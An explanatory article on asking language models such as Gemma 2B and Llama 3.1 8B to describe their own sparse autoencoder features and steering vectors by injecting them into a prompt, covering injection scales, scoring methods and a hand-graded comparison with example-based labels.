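# Asking a language model to explain its own sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

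## What is injected, and how a description is judged

A language model processes text as vectors, which are long, unlabeled lists of numbers. Researchers can identify individual directions in these vectors that seem to stand for something, such as a topic or a habit of flattery. To find out what a direction stands for, they usually show a second language model some texts in which the direction is strongly present and ask it for a short summary. In self-explanation, the researcher instead asks the original model a question such as "What is the meaning of X?", without showing it those texts. The researcher inserts the direction into the model's processing at the position of X and takes the model's answer as the description.

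### The residual stream and its features

A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position alone. Both add their result to what is already there:

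h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. This running sum is called the residual stream, and in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers at each token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will process it as if an earlier layer had added it.

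Neurons, the individual units of a network, are poor objects of study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

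A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small network that researchers train on vectors recorded from one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns a recorded vector h, of length d, into a much longer list z of m feature activations, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, based on the sum of the entries of z, penalises using many features at once. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the K largest entries of z. The trained SAE has a dictionary of perhaps 16,000 or 131,000 features, of which only a few dozen are active at any one token.

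A toy case has d = 2 and m = 3. Let the three columns of W_dec be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let the encoder use the same three vectors with biases −1.7, −1.7 and 0, and let the decoder's bias be zero. For h = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5, 1.6 − 1.7 = −0.1 and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. The negative values become 0, so z = (0, 0, 2), and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which reconstructs h exactly from one feature. The first two features, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, would also reconstruct h exactly, but the sparsity penalty would be 2.8λ instead of 2λ.

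The column (0.6, 0.8) is the third feature's decoder direction, and it is what goes into the prompt. Anyone who has the SAE's weights can copy it without running any text through the model.

The injected decoder direction is only half of the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors: an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature activates, and a decoder direction that the feature writes into the stream when it does. In SAEs for Gemma 2 (a family of open models from Google), the two are closely aligned. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early-layer features match a coherent cluster of input tokens on the encoder side, but almost none match a cluster of output tokens on the decoder side. In late layers the pattern reverses. Because injection uses the decoder direction, while texts that activate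 a feature are evidence about the encoder vector, some disagreement between the two kinds of description is to be expected even when both are right.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is also a direction in the residual stream, but it comes from prompts that somebody chose. To make one for politeness, a researcher runs the model on polite prompts and on rude ones, records the residual stream at the same layer each time, and subtracts the rude average from the polite average. If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), the steering vector is (3, 0), because whatever the two sets share cancels out. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes should make the text more polite.

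A contrast vector is a model's activation on one prompt minus its average activation over many prompts. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, made one for each of 49,637 Wikipedia article titles. They recorded the activation at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracted the mean activation.

Steering and contrast vectors have an advantage as test material, because the researcher knows how the prompts differed and so has an expected answer. An SAE feature arrives with no such key. (The key is imperfect: if the polite prompts also happened to be longer, length is in the vector as well.)

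### Labels written from example texts

The standard way to name an SAE feature comes from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages on which a GPT-2 neuron was active and asked it for a short explanation. In its announcement under the same title, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than humans. SAE features have proved easier to label than neurons, and the same procedure is used for them.

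Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly. For each feature they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and list their strengths. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then reads the snippets and writes one concise description of what they have in common. In a worked example from their prompt, "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" are marked, and the description is about common idioms with a positive tone.

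Other pipelines rely more on the strongest activations. Neuronpedia, a public website, uses a feature's five top-activating sentences. Several later experiments use its labels as training data or as a standard of comparison.

Writing the descriptions has become cheap. Paulo and colleagues put it at $200 for a million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind their pipeline, estimated for an earlier version that 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against roughly $200,000 with older methods. The computation for the corpus run is harder to reduce, since every new SAE needs its own run, as Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer*. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) estimate that the run for the MLP features of the small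 model Gemma 2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, even with a modest sample of 25,000 sequences. One of their methods, which reads the promoted tokens directly from the feature's vector, needs about 140 times fewer.

A corpus can also fail to activate some features. In the run by Paulo and colleagues, 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired, so there were no examples to summarise. With text closer to the SAE's training data, this fell to 1%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma 2 2B features that Neuronpedia lists as dead and built prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream.

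Even for a feature that fires often, the strongest examples can mislead. Paulo and colleagues describe one whose top examples all concern buffers (barriers, chemical buffers, data buffers). From those, the explainer model wrote a label about the concept of a buffer. A sample from the whole range of activations also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label written from that sample covered them. A judge sorted active from inactive texts with 74% accuracy using the first label and 93% using the second. But wider sampling sometimes gives a worse label. For a feature about food and leftovers, the mixed sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, with 54% accuracy (near chance), while the label from the top examples reached 89%.

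A second weakness, which more examples do not fix, is that activating texts show when a feature is on but not how it changes what the model writes next. Gur-Arieh and colleagues show a feature that fires on sentences about business and financial competition. When they amplify it, the model leans towards the concept of war. The feature seems to be about trade wars and bidding wars, which neither the activating texts nor the amplified output reveals alone. The evidence on neurons is harsher. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations OpenAI generated with GPT-4 and found that even the most confident had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

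### Putting a vector into a prompt

Two papers of 2024 supplied the alternative. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, gave it a general notation. A model M reads a source prompt S, and the researcher copies out the residual stream h(ℓ, i) at source layer ℓ and token position i. A mapping function f may change this vector, or leave it alone. A target model M*, often the same model, then reads a different prompt T, and when the computation reaches target layer ℓ* the researcher overwrites the vector at position i*:

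h̄(ℓ*, i*) ← f(h(ℓ, i))

The model then generates text from there. If the target prompt asks for a description, comparing the outputs for successive source layers can show how an idea forms. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions from early layers were about Great Britain, those from later layers were about the Great Depression, and only those from still later layers were about the king. Without any training data, the method also beat probes (small classifiers trained on activations) on six of twelve tasks about facts and common sense, and roughly matched them on five more.

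Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) did much the same with Llama 2 70B Chat in *SelfIE*. Their prompt contained a placeholder, repeated five times, followed by the start of a reply introducing a summary of the message. At layer 3, they replaced every placeholder with the vector under study. To test the method, they took the vector at the last mention of an object in short stories from a text-based game, and had the model choose between two possible states of that object. The model chose correctly in 60–80% of cases, depending on the source layer, which was about as good as a probe trained on 100 samples.

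A model's description of a vector may include general knowledge that did not come from the vector. For example, a model that has picked up "Mount Everest" from a vector can go on to write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that information can be decoded from a vector with the help of the later layers. Chen and colleagues compute how much each generated word's probability drops without the injection, and words with a small drop are probably filler.

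For an SAE feature, there is no source prompt. The decoder direction w replaces h(ℓ, i), an idea that Kharlapenko and colleagues tried in August 2024. The function f usually multiplies w by a number α, called the injection scale, so f(w) = αw. With the toy direction (0.6, 0.8) and α = 10, the residual stream at X becomes (6, 8).

Implementations differ in two respects that matter for comparing results. Pepper and colleagues replace the placeholder's vector outright, and do so at layer 0, before the first layer has run, although their directions come from deeper in the model. That can only work if a direction means roughly the same thing at different depths. Chen and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, on the grounds that all layers add to one common sum. Meng and colleagues inject at the layer the direction came from, and add to what is there:

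h′ = h + α n̄ w/‖w‖

where n̄ is the average length of the residual stream over the injected positions. Here α is a relative scale: if n̄ is 50, then α = 0.5 adds a vector of length 25, whatever the original length of w.

### Scores for a description

SAE features have no known correct descriptions to compare against, so researchers have come up with several other ways to judge a description. The examples in the table use the buffer feature, except for the last row, which uses the trade war feature. The numbers are invented.

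| Score | Procedure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | A judge who has only the description sorts texts into active and inactive | With "the concept of a buffer", the judge accepts a text about buffer zones and wrongly rejects one about Buffy |
| Generation | A language model writes texts from the description; the score is the share that activate the feature | Seven of ten sentences about buffers activate it: 70% |
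| Simulator | A judge predicts the activation at each token; the score is the correlation with the true values | On "The buffer tank leaked", true values of 0, 8, 0, 0 and guesses of 0, 10, 10, 0 give 0.58 |
| Reference agreement | A judge compares the description with an existing label; the score is the share of features that match | "Buffer zones and buffer solutions" matches "the concept of a buffer" |
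| Input | A model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not; the first five need the higher mean activation | Activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 against five zeros: a pass |
| Output | A judge picks which of three sets of steered texts fits the description | With "war", the judge picks the set full of battles: a pass |

Paulo and colleagues proposed detection as a cheaper replacement for the simulator score of Bills and colleagues. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation. Random descriptions get a median detection accuracy of 0.51, and the paper's own labels get about 0.74. Pepper and colleagues report detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted texts that are active with the share of active texts that the judge accepts. Detection only requires a description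 to identify the right kind of passage, whereas simulation requires it to identify the exact token. Detection and simulation scores track human ratings about equally well, with correlations near 0.6, but across 800 descriptions they correlate with each other at only 0.44.

For generation, Pepper and colleagues count a text as a hit if the feature is active anywhere in it, however weakly. They also report coverage, the share of features that at least one text activates. The input score of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is similar but less strict. The description in the table's example passes, although its hit rate would be 20%.

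Of the six scores, only the output score measures how a feature affects the model's writing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify or suppress the feature at four strengths while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same for two random features. They then ask GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of texts matches the description. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. For residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on the texts that most activate the feature, and 56.5% with descriptions based on the tokens that the feature's vector promotes. On the input score, the descriptions based on activating texts did better.

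That reversal complicates reference agreement, the main measure Meng and colleagues use. The reference is itself a guess based on texts that activate the feature, and Meng and colleagues say that agreement with it does not establish correctness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-side and output-side descriptions of 100 features for which both descriptions had passed both tests. In 36 cases, the two referred to different aspects of the feature. If a self-explanation describes the output side of such a feature, a strict judge will count a good description as a failure.

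Contrast vectors allow descriptions to be scored against a known correct topic. Pepper and colleagues turn each generated description into a vector with a separate text-embedding model and find the nearest of their Wikipedia topics. Recall@1 is the share of descriptions whose nearest topic is the correct one, and recall@100 is the share whose correct topic is among the nearest hundred.

A low score on an SAE feature is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) object that scoring a feature through its description confuses the quality of the description with how interpretable the feature is. Comparing two descriptions of the same feature mostly avoids this problem, and the comparisons that matter for self-explanation are of this kind.

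The choice of score still matters because detection and generation can rank the same two descriptions in opposite orders. A description scores well on generation if it names something that reliably activates the feature, and on detection if it covers everything that does. For the buffer feature, a writer who has only the narrow label will produce sentences about buffer solutions and buffer zones, and nearly all of them should activate the feature, so the generation score is high. A detection judge with that label rejects the texts about Buffy, and the score drops to the 74% that Paulo and colleagues measured. The wide label lets the judge accept those texts, but it also mentions zones and cushions, so a writer may well produce a sentence about a sofa cushion that doesn't activate the feature.

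Pepper and colleagues consider generation the more relevant test for self-explanation, because the method starts from a vector rather than a collection of activating texts. Their argument has some merit, but the test doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, since texts written to fit a description can't reveal the activating texts it leaves out.

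## Asking Gemma 2B what a feature means, and how the injection scale changes the answer

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked a small language model what its own SAE features mean, and got usable answers for many of them without training anything. They worked mostly on Gemma 2B, one of Google's first-generation Gemma models (the Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier is second-generation), with features from SAEs on layers 6 and 12. They had to choose an injection scale for each feature, and the answers depend so strongly on the scale that a good part of their work went into finding a way to choose it automatically.

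### The prompt and the replacement

The researchers write a user message, `What is the meaning of the word "X"?`, and the start of the model's reply, `The meaning of the word "X" is "`. The model continues from there. Because the reply is already partway through a definition, the model is unlikely to respond that X is only a letter.

The letter X occurs twice in this text. At layer 2, the researchers replace the residual stream at both positions with the scaled decoder direction αw. They leave the other positions alone, let the model write its answer, and repeat the process with other values of α. To compare the answers with existing labels, they generated 32 explanations for each feature, at scales from 0 to 200.

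Replacing the vector at layer 0 instead of layer 2, or replacing the input embedding itself, also works. The method otherwise follows that of Chen and colleagues, but does not repeat the placeholder. In the comments on *Self-explaining SAE features*, the team said that they had tried repeating it and that, as far as they remembered, this did not improve the answers about meaning much.

Paulo and colleagues mention the technique as a potentially cheaper form of automated interpretability. The saving comes from using a smaller model and not having to collect activating texts. However, the technique uses 32 answers from Gemma 2B in place of one from a larger model such as GPT-4, and somebody still has to pick among them.

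### Contradictory answers at low scales, generic ones at high scales

At low scales, Kharlapenko and colleagues often got widely varying explanations that contradicted one another. At high scales, the model tended to give empty definitions such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". For many features, the answer fits at a range of scales in between, but that range differs between features. A user who doesn't know the range for a feature has to read the answers at all scales.

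Reading the definitions doesn't always show which one is right, because the model writes wrong definitions as fluently as right ones. Pepper and colleagues, who ran the untrained method on Llama models, give the example of a feature that responds to code for event handlers (functions that a program runs when something happens, such as a mouse click). The model defined the feature as a small hill or mound of earth at a scale of 1, a device or system that detects and reports an event at 2, and a formal meeting at 3. The generation scores of the three definitions were 0%, 17% and 3%. Pepper and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked the example. The definition at 2 is partly right, but a reader who had only the three definitions would have no reason to prefer it to the hill.

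Ordinary words change similarly when their vectors become too short or too long. *Mapping the semantic void II* reports an experiment on GPT-J, an older open model, with the input embeddings of ten real tokens. For each token, such as "broccoli", the experimenter moved along a line from the mean of all 50,257 token embeddings through that token's embedding, and at each point had GPT-J complete a sentence about the token's typical definition. GPT-J always output its most probable next token, so the answers did not vary randomly.

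| Distance from the mean embedding | Definition of "broccoli" |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.20 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.51 | a person who is a member of the British Royal Family |
| 0.54 to 0.58 | a vegetable that is a member of the cabbage family |
| 0.90 to 1.00 (around the real embedding) | a vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 5.9 to 94 | a vegetable with a large head and a stalk |
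| 129 to 145 | a small, green, edible vegetable with a distinctive pungent odor and flavor |
| 400 to 1,000 | a person who is a member of a group of people with something in common (paraphrased) |

The definition can change very abruptly at the edges of the good range. At a distance of 126.42, the definition of "transistor" is still a device that amplifies or attenuates a signal, but at 126.47 it is a person who is a member of a group. Just inside the lower edge, answers are sometimes specific but false, like the one about the Royal Family.

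The range of scales that works for "broccoli" is also very wide, with an upper end more than 250 times its lower end. Most SAE features have a much narrower range. A likely reason is that GPT-J's training included the embedding of "broccoli" many times in that exact position in the network, while Gemma's training never put a lone decoder direction from layer 6 where a word should be at layer 2.

### Why the length of the vector matters

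Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the failures at low scales may occur because the signal is too weak for the model to detect. This doesn't explain the failures at high scales, and it leaves unclear what "weak" means, since a transformer is mostly insensitive to the length of the vectors it reads. The fuller account below is inferred from the architecture, not measured, and its numbers are invented.

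The equations for the residual stream given earlier left out one step. Before each attention block and each MLP, the model normalises the vector. In Gemma and Llama it computes

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / (‖h‖/√d)

where d is the number of entries in h, g is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Dividing by the length ‖h‖ means that norm(4w), norm(40w) and norm(400w) are all the same vector. So the first attention block after the injection gives exactly the same output at every scale above zero.

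The scale starts to matter when the model adds that output, u, to the residual stream. The stream at X is now αw + u, and the size of u does not depend on α. The MLP normalises this sum before processing it, but the proportions of w and u still depend on α. The same is true in every later block.

For example, suppose w has length 1 and, by some late layer, the blocks have together added an update of length 40 at right angles to w. (A real update would partly overlap with w and would change somewhat with α, because the later blocks would receive different mixtures as input.) The table gives the cosine of the angle between the stream at X and each of w and the update. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

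| Injection scale α | Cosine with the feature w | Cosine with the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 40 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

At a scale of 4, the late layers receive almost nothing but the updates from earlier layers, and the feature has nearly vanished. At 400, they receive almost nothing but the raw feature. In an ordinary prompt, the updates turn a token into a meaning step by step, as in the Patchscopes example of Alexander the Great. They may also copy in information from the surrounding text, such as the fact that this is the term to define. If the vector at X is so long that the updates barely change its direction, later layers can't use any of that, and the model falls back on a definition that would suit any word. At 40, the late layers receive useful amounts of both the feature and the updates.

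*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports measurements consistent with the results at low injection scales. In GPT2-XL, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer on average. The favoured explanation is that normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel what the stream already contains, but easy to overshadow it by writing something slightly larger. At that rate, the length doubles in about 16 layers, so an injected vector that starts out as long as its neighbours can end up as a small part of the total unless later layers keep adding to the same direction.

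This account also explains why a good scale for one model doesn't carry over to another. The scales that worked in Gemma 2B at layer 2 were often between 30 and 50, while Pepper and colleagues tried scales from 0.1 to 23.3 in Llama 3.1 8B at layer 0. The effect of a scale depends on the length of αw relative to what the model's own layers write, and this differs between models and between layers. A reader of *Self-explaining SAE features* therefore suggested setting the scale so that the injected vector is as long as the average vector at the other tokens. The relative scale of Meng and colleagues, described earlier, works in much the same way.

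Matching lengths is a sensible starting point, but it isn't enough. Pepper and colleagues normalize all their vectors to length 1 before scaling them, and the best scale still varies from vector to vector.

### Self-similarity, entropy and a composite of the two

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to find the good stretch for each feature from quantities inside the model, without looking at any labels. Their first measure is self-similarity:

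s(α) = cos(h(16, last), w)

Here h(16, last) is the residual stream at layer 16, near the end of the model, at the last token of the prompt. That token is the opening quotation mark, where the model predicts the first word of its definition. If the model has detected the feature at X and is about to describe it, h(16, last) should contain some trace of w.

Self-similarity rises as the scale leaves the range of contradictory answers, but it keeps rising past the best scale, while the answers turn generic. The table of cosines gives a reason to expect this. As the scale grows, the stream at X gets closer to pure w, so an attention head that copies from X will carry more of w to the quotation mark, even if the model can't use it. The measure can also be too low for a feature that the model describes well, because it compares a vector at layer 16 with a direction from layer 6 or 12. By layer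 16 the model may have turned the feature into a representation of the words it is about to write, which need not point along w. Still, a low peak often goes with a feature that the method can't explain, so Kharlapenko and colleagues also use the peak to detect failures.

The second measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer:

H(α) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of token t and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If four tokens have a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one of them has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A low value means that the model is nearly certain how its answer will begin.

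Entropy tends to grow at high scales, so it can flag the generic answers that self-similarity misses. It often has a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50, which frequently coincides with the best explanation. However, entropy is usually lowest at smaller scales, where the answers are contradictory, and sometimes at a scale of 0. At 0 the injected vector is zero, so the prompt is the same for every feature and the model's certainty can't depend on the feature.

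Kharlapenko and colleagues offer a justification for entropy in terms of mutual information, which is the number of bits that the first token t reveals about which feature f went in:

I(t; f) = H(t) − H(t | f)

H(t) is the entropy of the first token when the feature is unknown, and H(t | f) is its average entropy once the feature is known. The mutual information should be close to zero if the model ignores the feature and higher if the model describes it. For a given H(t), higher mutual information means a lower H(t | f).

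The weak point is the phrase "for a given H(t)". If one feature always makes the answer begin with "a" and another always makes it begin with "to", the entropy for each feature is 0 bits, H(t) is 1 bit, and you can tell from the first token which feature was injected. If both make the answer begin with "a", the entropy for each feature is still 0, but you can't tell them apart by the first token. Kharlapenko and colleagues call the argument highly speculative. They think it is correct in theory, but their preliminary experiments showed it to be weak, and they tell readers they can safely ignore it.

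The second case is also close to what happens in practice, because the first token of an English definition is often "a" and carries very little of the definition's meaning. Llama's answers about a hill, a device and a formal meeting all begin with "a", as does Gemma's generic answer about a word or phrase.

Since self-similarity errs towards high scales and entropy towards low ones, Kharlapenko and colleagues combined them. They normalise both and take a weighted difference:

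composite = β · self-similarity − (1 − β) · entropy

(They call the weight α, but that letter already stands for the injection scale.) Invented values for one feature show how it works:

| Scale | Self-similarity | Entropy | Composite, β = 0.5 | Composite, β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
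| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Choosing the scale by self-similarity alone would give 100, and by entropy alone would give 10. With equal weights, the composite gives 40, where entropy dips. With β = 0.8, self-similarity dominates and the composite gives 100 again.

The range of scales tested also affects the composite. Kharlapenko and colleagues divide each curve in their plots by its maximum. Suppose the composite uses the same normalisation and the researcher extends the test to a scale of 200, where entropy is twice as high as at 100 and self-similarity is no higher. This halves all the normalised entropies in the table, and with equal weights the scales of 40 and 100 tie at 0.25, although the answers at those scales have not changed.

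Kharlapenko and colleagues did not tune the weight much, and they expect better combinations exist. They still report that the composite puts the best scale among its top three far more often than self-similarity or entropy does alone. Keeping only the answers from those three scales did not lower agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, which was about 54%, compared with 51% for all 32. Three is a reasonable number to keep because, if the 32 scales are evenly spaced between 0 and 200, only three fall between 30 and 50.

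In the comments on *Self-explaining SAE features*, a reader suggested that the self-similarity curve has a bump in the middle, and that the edges of the bump might mark the range of scales that give correct answers. The team replied that they saw this often but not reliably. Random spikes sometimes disrupt this pattern, as does a slow rise at large scales or an entropy curve that peaks at the very beginning. They thought a person, or perhaps a peak-finding algorithm, could do better than their formula in such cases.

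Two other ideas did not help. The first was classifier-free guidance, a way of exaggerating the effect of a condition on what a model generates. The model predicts the next token twice, with and without the condition, and the final score for each token is

score = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀)

where s₁ is the score with the condition, s₀ is the score without it, and γ is the strength of the guidance. In this case the condition was the feature, and for the prediction without it Kharlapenko and colleagues put a normalised average of word embeddings at X. The idea is attractive because it should remove whatever the prompt contributes by itself. If "a" scores 5 both times, it stays at 5. If "adorable" scores 3 with the feature and 1 without, it rises to 5 at γ = 2. But guidance brought no significant improvement, and performance got worse at scales above 2 (presumably this means γ, since an injection scale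 of 2 would be tiny for Gemma). They also tried a version of the entropy measure that compared the first-token prediction with the prediction for an average token embedding. In most cases it behaved like plain entropy.

Pepper and colleagues choose the scale by scoring the descriptions it produces. They start with twelve fixed scales, each about 1.6 times the one before, and use a small subset of features to find the six neighbouring scales that work best. They then generate six descriptions per feature and keep the one with the highest generation or detection score. Because the best of six noisy scores would overstate the description's quality, they score the chosen description again with a new random seed and report only the second score. This method avoids the weaknesses of self-similarity and entropy, but it takes many extra runs of the model and needs the SAE (or stored activations from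 it) to check whether the feature fires. Pepper and colleagues also train an adapter that makes the answers less sensitive to scale.

### The words around the X

The generic answers at high scales may come partly from the prompt, which calls X a word. Gemma typically answers that X is a word or phrase. In a series of experiments posted in the comments in August 2024, Minh Nguyen tested this on feature 4088, which stands for "mission". Nguyen replaced "word" in the prompt with "concept" or "number" and got slightly different explanations at the higher scales. Nguyen concluded that the surrounding text was interfering with the feature, and cut that text down until the user's message was only "X"? and the reply began with "X" and an opening quotation mark.

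With this short prompt, the answers at high scales drifted towards letters and characters. The letter X still seemed to influence the answers, although the injection had overwritten it. So Nguyen replaced X with the special token that Gemma uses for text it cannot decode, hoping this token would have no meaning of its own.

The most detailed comparison is on feature 14054, which fires on words that begin with "Char". Nguyen shows three answers for each prompt at each of two scales, 21.84 and 27.05. With the original prompt, all six answers define the feature as some amount, quantity or value. At the lower scale, one answer to the short prompt with X names "char" but describes it as a letter of the alphabet, and another mentions a letter in "charm". At the higher scale, the answers to that prompt are about objects and jewellery. With the unknown-text token, five of the six answers begin with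 "char" or "Charlie", which fits Nguyen's estimate that the model outputs the exact token about 80% of the time. The definitions that follow are still wrong (a piece of metal, a thing of small size), but the feature has no meaning to define because it represents a spelling.

This evidence is thin, because Nguyen judged the answers by eye and based the claim that they were clearer "across the board" on four features. But there is good reason to expect some leakage from the placeholder. When the injection happens at layer 2, the earlier layers have already processed the letter X, and the tokens after it may have copied information from it before the replacement. Pepper and colleagues make the same point about their own prompt, which drops the phrase "the word" and uses an unassigned reserved token as its placeholder. They add that the neutral token is unnecessary in their case, because they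 inject at layer 0, before any layer has processed the original token.

Nguyen also tried injecting at earlier layers, at another commenter's suggestion, and found the explanations stronger and more direct on the three features tested. This is what one would expect if leakage is the problem. Nguyen remained wary of the change because it moves the injection even further from the layer the feature came from.

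The injection scale has to be chosen together with the wording of the prompt. When Nguyen added "Explain", "refers to" or "means" to the short prompt, the answers at higher scales got worse. With longer prompts, multiplying the vector by a further 2 to 5 made the answers slightly clearer and more robust. So a scale that works with one wording may be too low for another, and the dip at 30 to 50 is specific to the prompt as well as the model. Repeating the placeholder 10 to 50 times didn't noticeably help, and none of Gemma's other special tokens worked better than the one for unknown text.

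With one of Nguyen's prompts, the scale hardly mattered. Nguyen took five to ten of a feature's top activating texts from Neuronpedia, replaced each activating word with the placeholder, and injected the feature's vector there. For a feature that fires on "compile", Gemma produced that word at every scale from 10 to 100. Nguyen made sure the word appeared nowhere in the prompt, but the model may have guessed it from the context. One of the sentences was about web beacons that gather information on how people interact with emails, and "compile" fits the gap well. Running the same texts without the injected vector would show how much the vector contributes. The prompt also requires activating texts, which self-explanation was supposed to make unnecessary. It failed on a feature for pairs of names, for which the short prompt had at least produced descriptions of relationships.

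## One hundred disputed features: self-explanations against labels from example texts

Nguyen judged the answers for a few features by eye. To find out how often self-explanation works, Kharlapenko and colleagues compared it with Neuronpedia's example-based labels on thousands of features. They used half of the features of the layer 6 SAE for Gemma 2B, or about 8,192 of the 16,384 that Neuronpedia lists. They dropped the features whose self-similarity stayed low at every scale, and had Llama 70B judge whether Gemma's explanations of the rest agreed with the labels. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 explanations per feature and about 54% with the top three by the composite measure.

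Oddly, the full set of 32 explanations did worse than three of them. If a single match had been enough, a consistent judge would have found at least as many matches in the full set. Presumably the contradictory and generic answers from the other scales sometimes led Llama 70B to overlook a good one. If so, the composite measure helped mainly by making the explanations easier to judge.

Neither percentage has a baseline. Among 32 answers on all sorts of subjects, one may fit the label of an unrelated feature by luck. Pairing each feature's answers with another feature's label would show how often that happens, but Kharlapenko and colleagues report no such check. Their filter also removed features on which they expected the method to fail, and they don't give the number. (The filter makes mistakes too. Feature 8912, for "Sara" and "trace", has high self-similarity, but Gemma can't explain it.)

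### Two gradings of the same features

Agreement with a label is a poor measure of a self-explanation if the label is wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore randomly chose 100 features for which Llama 70B had classified the 32 self-explanations as disagreeing with the label. They graded the self-explanations and labels by hand under two standards, one more forgiving towards self-explanation.

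| Result | Forgiving | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the self-explanation is correct | 33 | 20 |
| Both are correct | 30 | 29 |
| Only the label is correct | 9 | 21 |
| Neither is correct | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |
| Both are correct, but the correct self-explanation is outside the top three | 5 | 10 |

Under the forgiving standard, self-explanation wins by 33 to 9. Under the strict one, the result is a tie.

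Kharlapenko and colleagues use feature 11866 to show why two standards are needed. Its strongest activations are all on the word "compile", and it activates weakly on some synonyms. The label correctly identifies it as a "compile" feature, whereas Gemma's explanations give the broader meaning of the word. Both descriptions pass if they only have to capture the concept, but only the label passes if they have to identify what activates the feature most.

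The prompt makes this outcome likely because it asks for a meaning, and a definition rarely repeats the word it defines. To take an invented example, Gemma might define "compile" as "to gather information into one place". That is a fair definition, but it also fits "collect" and "assemble", so a reader who wants to predict when the feature will fire can't tell which word it responds to most. Unlike the bare word, though, the definition accounts for the feature's weak activations on synonyms.

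The "compile" case explains only part of the difference between the two columns. A stricter standard for self-explanations should not change the number of correct labels, but the rows total 44 correct labels in the forgiving grading and 60 in the strict one. At most eight of the 16 additional labels can belong to features that the graders had first called hard to interpret, so at least eight labels must have changed from wrong to right. Correct self-explanations fell by only nine, from 68 to 59, so the labels account for more of the difference. Perhaps the graders applied each standard to both descriptions, so that a label naming a single word was too narrow under the forgiving standard but correct under the strict one. They may also have changed their minds about some features.

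Also, only 41 features have a winner under the strict grading, and self-explanation wins 20 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its share of wins is roughly 34% to 64%.

A reader asked in the comments how the graders knew which description was correct. Kharlapenko and colleagues replied that they had used their own judgement, "a (potentially very inaccurate) proxy", after looking at a random sample of texts at different levels of activation. The reader remained sceptical, having often seen explanations that seemed right fail when someone used them to predict a feature's activations. For example, a feature might seem to respond to a particular word but fire on only some occurrences of it, with no pattern that the reader could find.

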